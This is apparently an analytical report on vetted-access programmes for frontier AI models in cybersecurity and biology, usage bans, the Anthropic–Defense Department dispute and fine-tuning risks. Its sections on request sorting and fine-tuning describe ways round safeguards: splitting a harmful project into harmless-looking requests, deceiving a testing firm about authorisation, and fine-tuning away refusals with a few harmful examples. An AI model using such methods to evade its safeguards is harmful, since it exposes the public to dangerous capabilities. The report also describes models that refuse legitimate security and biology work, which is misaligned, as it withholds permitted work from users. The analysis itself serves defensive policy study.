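Anthropic expects most companies that run power grids to need only Defense Access, not the top tier, because they are protecting the grid rather than attacking it. An applicant for Specialized Access has to list the activities it needs that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Most identity checks don't include this kind of test of need. Even a trustworthy firm is better off without access to the most dangerous techniques if it has no use for them, if only because an intruder could take over its account.

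In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding. The ban on using Claude for denial-of-service attacks applies even to testers who may have a legitimate reason to try one on a client's servers.

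The American government's influence extends beyond the top tier. Anthropic has been expanding Glasswing with the government, focusing on organisations that protect important infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also mentions export controls on Mythos 5. After these were lifted, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations. Vetted users' access therefore depends on the government's willingness to let the company run its programme.

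Approval for any tier covers an organisation's own code, products and systems. Each client service or product needs a separate application signed by a named company officer, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Products that don't let customers direct Claude qualify only if they are defensive, so one that automatically attacked its customers' networks would not qualify. If a firm serves clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme altogether.

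### OpenAI's route to Daybreak, and the limits on Astra

OpenAI started with a broader group and has become more selective with its newest models. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. From the start, anyone who needed an even more permissive model had to express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

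In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which declines fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI gave the American and British government testing institutes access to the model so they could examine its abilities and safeguards. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. It was supposed to be more permissive, but OpenAI later found that it completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

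The August reorganisation created the current tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and other offensive work. It includes the specialised Cyber models, except GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, to Daybreak customers shortly before the general public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also planned to release the model's advanced security skills in stages, first to a group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue.

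By November that second stage had not arrived. OpenAI says that on both the original Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, ordinary customers and Blue members get the same standard safeguards. Only Red members get reduced refusals, and only when they have switched Daybreak on for the request. Since individuals can't apply for Red, an independent researcher has no regular way to use either Astra model with looser safeguards, though she can use Blue with an older or smaller model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

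The delay may well be right for a model that can take over a defended network by itself. But if a staged release has no date for its next stage, defenders can't easily tell it from a permanent restriction, and they need to know which it is to plan next year's work.

OpenAI runs a separate program, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, for firms that serve outside clients. Approved partners, including the consulting firm Accenture, can build OpenAI's security models into products, managed services and client work. This makes the models available to companies that cannot staff their own security teams.

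### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for these programmes is that defenders will repair software before attackers can exploit it. In their published results, the companies report much more about finding flaws than about repairing them.

Nolan reported that Anthropic claimed at Glasswing's launch that Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protective barriers. The model also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. The kernel flaws could let someone with limited rights on a computer gain more.

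These add up to at least 410 flaws. OpenAI names one as fixed, a high-severity flaw in V8 that Google repaired and catalogued as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI was still working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to report and repair the mobile, database and kernel flaws. Others may have been repaired since, so the one named repair does not show how many were fixed. But until the 400 kernel flaws are repaired, anyone who steals the list or runs a similar model can use them.

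These figures are also weaker evidence for restricted access than they appear, because OpenAI's own staff used the model to find the flaws. The results show what the model can do when experts use it, but they don't measure what the hundreds of approved teams have done with it. The evidence from customers is mostly testimony. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that quotation, presumably over less enthusiastic ones.

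Researchers could settle the matter by comparing the number of serious flaws that participants repaired before anyone attacked them with the number they would have repaired using ordinary models, but those data are difficult to collect. A simpler figure, the median time between a model finding a flaw and users receiving the repair, would also help a great deal.

Both companies seem to know that fixing vulnerabilities is the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can generate more reports in a week than they can handle in a year. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and has since set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, partly for patching. The credits pay for use of the model, but a maintainer still has to read each patch and decide whether to accept it.

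### A penetration test that the owner never authorised

Suppose a respected testing firm has Red Team Access and Anthropic's approval to serve clients. A man asks the firm to attack a network and report every way in, saying that the network is his company's when it belongs to a competitor.

Every fact that Anthropic has checked about the firm is true. Penetration testing is permitted, and the firm's requests look just like the ones it makes on an honest job. The rule against clients steering the model doesn't help either, because the firm's own staff run the test, review the results and hand over the report the man wanted.

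When they apply for access, in-house and government red teams must confirm to Anthropic that they get the system owner's permission for each test. Commercial testing firms may also do only authorised testing, but Anthropic asks them for credentials or samples of past work instead of this confirmation. This seems backwards, because an in-house team usually works for the owner of the systems, while a commercial firm has to rely on what a stranger tells it.

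OpenAI's rules are clearer about blame. Daybreak members may test only systems that they own or operate, or that they have explicit permission to test. Its policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use work "without proper authorization" as well as work with malicious intent, so the deceived firm would be in breach even though it meant no harm. That gives firms a reason to check their clients carefully. OpenAI also advises customers to specify which systems an AI agent may access and to enforce those limits in software. This would keep the agent out of a third company's network, but the firm would still base the list of permitted systems on the client's false account.

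The firm could catch this fraud by asking the client to put a code chosen by the firm on the server, much as website owners prove control of a site before they receive a security certificate. Neither Anthropic's instructions nor OpenAI's overview includes this requirement. The man would fail the test because he doesn't control the competitor's server. A disgruntled employee of the competitor might pass because he has access to the server, even though he has no right to order an attack on it. To catch him, the firm would need a letter from a company officer and a phone call to a number it had looked up itself.

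Developers can't easily verify that a testing firm has permission for each job. They approve the firm once, but every job needs its own permission, sometimes from several owners, for example when the client's software runs on rented machines. A restricted deployment therefore leaves its most important check to the vetted user. That's tolerable if the user is competent and has a reputation to lose, which is the best argument for the demanding entry conditions of the offensive tiers. Testing firms could also be deceived about permission before AI, so the model mainly adds speed.

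### Biology: fewer defenders and no patches

Software defenders often need the same skills as attackers. They have to find the same flaws, and they may have to write exploits to prove that the flaws matter. Once a fix exists, the software's maker can send it to millions of machines. Both points apply less well in biology. People who model epidemics or watch for outbreaks rarely need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and protection against a disease can't be sent out like a software update. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from choosing a biological target to approval of a drug in the United States at 10 to 15 years. A head start of a few months therefore helps much less in biology than it does in patching a browser.

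This is a reason to restrict the dangerous part of biology to fewer people and for longer, but that part is hard to separate from beneficial research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

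Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious person, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects such a question, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 5. This affected many people who only wanted to understand a blood test. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches to Opus 5 in its own testing. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

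Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic was setting up such access in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. The program is separate from the exemption for security work, so a penetration tester with the highest tier of cyber access gets the same biology safeguards as anyone else. This separation is appropriate because security certificates are not evidence that someone can run a safe laboratory.

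OpenAI instead built a family of special models, GPT-Rosalind, and launched it in April 2026 for selected business customers in the United States. Early users included Moderna and Amgen. In September it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have proper oversight, and keep the model within a secure, well-managed group of users. This comes close to the 2023 idea of deployment only for beneficial applications. The test is vaguer than the one for security work, where a document can show that a company authorised a penetration test. Public benefit is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI evidently counts commercial drug development, since it gave access to Moderna and Amgen.

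According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relied on vetted access as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For its widely available flagship models, OpenAI uses automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model produces them, but it didn't deploy them for this model. Instead, it looks for misuse afterwards and can then narrow or withdraw access.

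Not blocking answers is an odd choice in the field where a harmful answer is hardest to undo. If a scientist at an approved company turns malicious, only the model's own refusals can stop her from getting an answer when she asks, and jailbreaks are designed to bypass refusals. Blocking would interrupt honest virologists, which the programme is meant to avoid. OpenAI can also point out that it didn't train this version specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and that GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computation, did better on the relevant tests. This makes the model less worrying than its name and purpose suggest, though the same may not be true of its successors.

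OpenAI has since divided the programme into two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier biology. Discovery users get the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards, and they are monitored more strictly than Research users. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is open only to some of the organisations in the Research tier. A lab at an American university can apply through its lead scientist, but sharing a university email domain doesn't extend that lab's approval to other labs.

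A separate arrangement serves organisations that want to use the ordinary models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a contract that limits them to the work in their approved application, which may include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. The customer must put a named person in charge of insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. None of these routes is open to a biologist working alone. Such biologists are probably far rarer than independent security researchers, and an applicant who grows pathogens without an institution is a cause for concern anyway.

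OpenAI also pays for access to GPT-Rosalind for work aimed directly at biological threats. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces this sponsorship for developers of tools for early detection, screening and epidemic modelling, along with wider access for American and allied government bodies. One partner is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to shorten vaccine development to 100 days.

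Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* must explain who will do the work, what success would look like, how they will conduct the work responsibly and how they will share the results. The program gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. Sharing is more appropriate for an epidemic model or a better air filter than for a study of which mutations defeat a vaccine, so a programme that vets users before giving them access should examine what they intend to publish just as closely.

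The results in biology are so far mostly test scores. In one test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the April model predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences, and the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of past human experts. On a set of laboratory problems, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. That is a real but modest advantage, and no drug or vaccine could be expected from it within a few months.

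### Managed access to biological design tools

Besides models that answer questions, biologists use biological design tools, which are specialised programs that propose or assess proteins, DNA and other molecules. Many of these tools are free to download, and restricting a general model does not affect access to them.

In a test described in its system card, OpenAI asked GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins that control genes. It compared the designs with those of Ledidi, a simple, free method. OpenAI would have considered the capability significant if the model's designs had beaten Ledidi's 80% of the time, but they fell well short. On this narrow task, an applicant whom OpenAI turned away could do better with Ledidi. The task is a long way from making a weapon, and using Ledidi takes some skill, but a general model can supply that skill. OpenAI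 trains GPT-Rosalind to choose and operate scientific tools, and it offers everyone a free plug-in that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public tools and data sources.

Managed access would apply the same vetting to the design tools. Developers would keep each tool on a server instead of posting its weights, check each user's institution and purpose, and monitor requests. This would be much harder to organise than Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind. Small academic groups build many of these tools and have nobody to review applications, and other scientists expect to inspect the code and run it on their own machines. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

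A graded vetting scheme would fit better than a uniform one. Most design tools could stay open, and vetting could begin with the few new ones that are good at predicting properties such as how easily a virus spreads or escapes immunity. A shared gatekeeper, perhaps a national laboratory or a large research funder, could review users for small groups. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for screening mutant enzymes. One accountable institution would then control both the general model and the specialised tool. A vetting scheme that covered only one of them would not account for what they can do together.

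## Prohibited applications and how requests are sorted

Some uses of a model are forbidden even to customers who pass every check. An application prohibition bans a use because of its purpose, and it can have three parts. A written rule in a usage policy or contract describes the forbidden use. A technical block makes the model decline or stops its answer from reaching the user. A sanction is the developer's response to a customer who breaks the rule, such as restricting or closing the account.

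A prohibition can lack some of these parts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban in Anthropic's terms for the US military on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and couldn't see how the military used the model, so it had little prospect of discovering a breach. The ban later led to two lawsuits.

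### What the policies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a usage policy for the general public. The versions in force at the end of 2025 were most alike on cyberattacks, since all three banned malicious attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly banned weapons development, while Google relied on broader bans on terrorism and illegal activity. Google forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and Anthropic had a similar rule. OpenAI banned particular surveillance techniques, such as building facial-recognition databases without consent. Google reserved the right to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm.

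The rules can vary by customer. Anthropic's policy for military work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But Anthropic said in October 2026 that, in its programme for security workers, it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those organisations are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

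When OpenAI launched its own programme for security workers in February 2026, it listed conduct it still wanted to prevent, including stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and "destructive or unauthorized testing". The last phrase covers two different bans. A developer can often recognise a destructive test from the steps the user asks for, but an unauthorised test may look exactly like an authorised one.

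### From a rule to a decision on one request

To apply a policy to individual requests, a developer has to turn it into categories that software can recognise. One scheme divides requests into benign, high-risk dual-use and prohibited. Anthropic's rules for security work fit this pattern.

| Category | Examples | Ordinary account | Vetted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reviewing code, patching known issues, sorting security alerts | Allowed | Allowed |
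| High-risk dual-use | Analysing malware, validating exploits, penetration testing | Safeguards may block it | Allowed if the access tier covers it |
| Prohibited | Extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" falls near the border between the first two categories. An October version of Anthropic's instructions listed finding flaws in one's own source code as something every user may do. The later version omits this example, but the rule may not have changed.

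Developers can't easily vary refusal training by customer, so it suits requests they want to refuse from everyone. A classifier typically scores each request or answer by how likely it is to belong to a category, and the system blocks anything above a cut-off. The developer can raise the cut-off for one account, or switch off the dual-use category entirely. A vetted tester can therefore get an answer to a request that the system would block if it came from an unvetted user.

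Classifiers block some permitted requests and let through some prohibited ones, and developers have to measure both error rates by testing. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system can fall back to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does when it passes biology questions to Opus 5. An honest student still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model would have told him anyway. False alarms therefore do less harm, so the developer can use a more cautious classifier. This works only as long as the weaker model is itself safe to offer, which may change as weaker models improve.

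### Bans that no access tier lifts

Even in its highest tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and causing damage in the physical world.

These bans can be absolute because honest security work almost never requires the forbidden act. A tester can show that an intruder could wipe a hospital's records by breaking into the server and leaving a harmless file there. There is also nobody who could give permission for extortion or election interference. A company can consent to an attack on its own network, but it can't consent on behalf of voters.

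An absolute ban is easier to apply than a conditional one because the developer doesn't need to know who the customer is. Attackers can't get around it with a forged certificate, since no certificate grants an exemption. But the ban also blocks people with an unusual but legitimate need, such as the testers who can't use Claude for denial-of-service attacks.

Even an absolute ban needs interpretation. An administrator who asks for a script to erase 5,000 retired laptops wants to destroy a lot of data, and she should get the script. The ban is presumably aimed at data whose owner wants to keep it, so the answer again depends on who owns the computers. Anthropic also forbids any request with stated malicious intent. That rule hardly affects honest users, but an attacker can evade it by not giving his reasons.

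### Three requests

Suppose a security worker asks for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a published flaw is real. On an ordinary account, Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt her. The Defense Access tier covers validating vulnerabilities, and the Red Team Access tier also covers developing exploits for authorised attacks. Validating a flaw and developing an exploit differ little, because a program that proves the flaw on her test machine may also work on someone else's. The decision therefore depends more on her tier than on the code, and its reliability depends on how well users are vetted for that tier. If she says she wants to lock a company's files for ransom, the request is prohibited in every tier.

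Questions about how easily a virus spreads are harder to sort, because they range from school biology to weapons research with no obvious dividing line. "Why does measles spread more easily than flu?" is a textbook question. A request for changes that would help an animal virus spread between people could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning a pandemic. A question about how researchers measured transmission in a published experiment falls between the two.

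Fable 5's classifier blocks all of virology, which stops the dangerous request but can also catch harmless ones. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense for doubtful virology requests, since most people asking about measles don't need the strongest model. It's less useful for the exploit, where the tester may need the stronger model and can prove her profession. Permission also counts for less in biology than in network security, where the owner can authorise an attack, because nobody can consent to a pandemic on everyone else's behalf. The developer therefore has to rely on the laboratory's own oversight.

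The third case is a harmful project that an attacker divides into harmless-looking parts, requesting each one separately, perhaps in different conversations, and combining the answers himself. A filter that checks each request separately fails because the harm comes from the combination. Making the filter stricter doesn't help much, since it would then have to block the same harmless requests from everyone else.

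A filter without memory discards the evidence that builds up over a series of requests. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious, and each request in a series is three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one. After one request, the chance that the user is malicious is about 0.3%, far too low to justify a block. Without memory, the estimate is the same 0.3% for every later request. If the requests count as independent evidence, six of them together raise the chance to about 42%, and eight raise it to about 87%.

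The real figures would be lower, because honest users also send related requests in series, as when a virologist asks many questions about viruses. In some projects, each part is just as likely to come from an honest user as from an attacker, and only the way the parts fit together is suspicious. In either case, the developer has to look at the account's history. It can't do this if it stores no records, and the history is much less useful if the attacker spreads his requests over several accounts or sends half of them to a rival's model.

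### Licences for open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the developer can enforce its prohibitions only through legal action. Some open-weight licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to pass the list on. If the developer discovers a breach, it can end the licence and sue.

A lawsuit is unlikely to succeed against a determined attacker. The developer first has to learn of the breach, and use on a private computer usually leaves no public trace. Someone who got the weights from a third party may never have accepted the licence. The developer might then have to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process rather than a human author produces them. Some users will also live in countries whose courts won't help.

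There is little evidence on how many users comply, and most of it consists of breaches that became public, such as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool they had built from a Llama model. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but it couldn't take the weights back. In November of that year Meta announced that it would waive the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

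These cases don't show that most users ignore such licences, because news reports rarely cover users who obey them. A large company with a legal department probably complies. But a licence has the least effect on people who already intend to break the law.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The best-known conflict over a use restriction involved the US Defense Department, a customer whose identity nobody doubted. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

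That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law didn't anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

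The Department's main objection was that a supplier should not limit the military beyond what the law requires. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, wrote that the terms would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said Anthropic had told the Department it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

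Michael's worry is understandable, since no commander wants to have to call a software company during an operation. His memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during fighting, but the evidence for this was poor. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Department was running it, and the government didn't rebut this. In court the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version.

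On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

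The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly stopped using Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to go to a different court for each of the two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Department, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

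| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. The law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract | Yes. The law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
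| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No. It excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No. The need for speed justified a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The different definitions in the two laws explain part of the disagreement, but not the opposite findings about speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Lin's order relies on the Department's own words, such as Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on the Department's years of accepting the restrictions without concern. The appeals court put more weight on Anthropic's refusal of a term the Department considered essential. The Department could probably have excluded Claude from its own systems for that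 reason alone. But the refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth also forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military, an order the government conceded had no legal basis.

Lin also blocked that order and the President's government-wide ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the other case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the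 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Department's supply chain.

### Whether a supplier may bind a government

Neither court held that the Department must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose another supplier. The dispute is over whether the government may also treat a supplier as a security threat for insisting on its terms.

The main argument for the government's position is accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden missions, officers would also have to study contracts before planning an operation. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

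Anthropic has a stronger case for its ban on autonomous weapons than for its ban on surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to set limits on uses for which its product isn't reliable enough, as with the load limit on a crane. The Department can do its own tests, but it gains little by punishing a supplier for admitting a weakness. This argument will no longer apply once the model becomes reliable. The surveillance ban is mainly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid. Anthropic may be right that the law is out of date, but a legislature is much better suited than a company to decide what to forbid.

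The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. When the company said it had no "kill switch", the majority answered that it still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. Every developer does that, and refusal training is one way to do it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

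Competition limits what a supplier can achieve even if it wins in court. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". A company can use its contract to keep its own model out of a surveillance programme, but it can't prevent the programme if a rival is willing to supply a model. Congress could prevent the programme by making it illegal, which would also exclude it from a contract for "all lawful uses".

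## Restrictions on fine-tuning

A model's refusals help enforce a ban only while the model stays as its developer trained it, and fine-tuning changes the model. Customers usually fine-tune for ordinary reasons, such as getting answers in their company's house style or better results on insurance claims.

In the usual form, supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples. Each consists of a standing instruction *s*, a user's request *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Starting from the existing weights θ, training looks for a change Δθ that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

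Σ −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer, so the sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. The formula has no term for safety or for preserving what the model learned in refusal training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a newer form, the customer supplies tasks and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common.

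Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which exposes abilities it already has, or it can add new abilities, for example if someone trains a general model on a large private collection of virus experiments. Anderljung and colleagues were worried about added abilities, but most of the evidence since then concerns removed refusals, probably because they are easier to study. Researchers can count refusals quickly, but testing whether a model has become better at designing pathogens requires experts and is itself risky.

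A narrow drug-discovery program gave an early sign of what specialised systems can do. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers set it to look for maximally toxic molecules. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two then-current models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. In some runs they trained on 10 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and in others on a standard public data set with no harmful purpose, such as Alpaca or Dolly. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the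 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the most harmful grade before and after tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

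The starting figures vary because the data sets used different system prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the same attack on Llama-2 took only five weight updates. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed these models only superficially.

The results from the harmless data sets are the greater problem for a scheme that relies on vetting, because an honest customer could have used that data. In both models, refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

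These figures measure how often the models answer requests. Removing GPT-3.5's refusals did not make it more capable, and a would-be attacker would probably have learned little from it. Losing refusals would matter far more in a model that can take over a company's network. Extra training can sharply reduce refusals in recent models too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all of the advanced security requests that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol refuses.

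Later work has not overturned the 2023 result. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers tests on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, attackers can still get past the safeguards on hosted fine-tuning with specially prepared data. But outsiders can run such tests only on models they are allowed to fine-tune, which rarely include the most capable ones.

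### Which models customers can tune

The surest control is not to offer fine-tuning for the riskiest models. This is already nearly the norm on the services that companies advertise, but safety may not be the reason.

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI explained the decision by saying that more advanced models need less fine-tuning.

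Cloud companies offer some alternatives. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists two OpenAI models, one of them by invitation only. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers one Claude model, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The cloud entries below date from mid-2026.

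| Service | Models that customers can tune | Who may tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Recent fine-tuning customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Customers generally |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, in its August 2025 version | Invited customers |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Customers generally |
| AWS | Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon's Nova models, some Llama models | Customers generally |

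Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024. When AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service, Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model, and Bedrock was the only fully managed service that could fine-tune a Claude model. Customers can therefore fine-tune older or lighter models, but GPT-6 Astra and the Mythos models appear on none of these lists.

If a developer withholds fine-tuning, some customers who need it will turn to open-weight models, which have become easy to tune. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a service that tunes open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without requiring customers to manage any machines. A developer that stops offering fine-tuning protects its own model but can no longer see what those customers do.

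### Controls on hosted fine-tuning

A provider that offers fine-tuning can restrict it to verified customers, as Microsoft partly does by requiring an invitation to fine-tune GPT-5. This keeps out strangers with bad intentions but doesn't prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training and doesn't notice that the refusals have weakened. This customer would pass any identity check. The students are not the provider's customers, so nobody has checked them.

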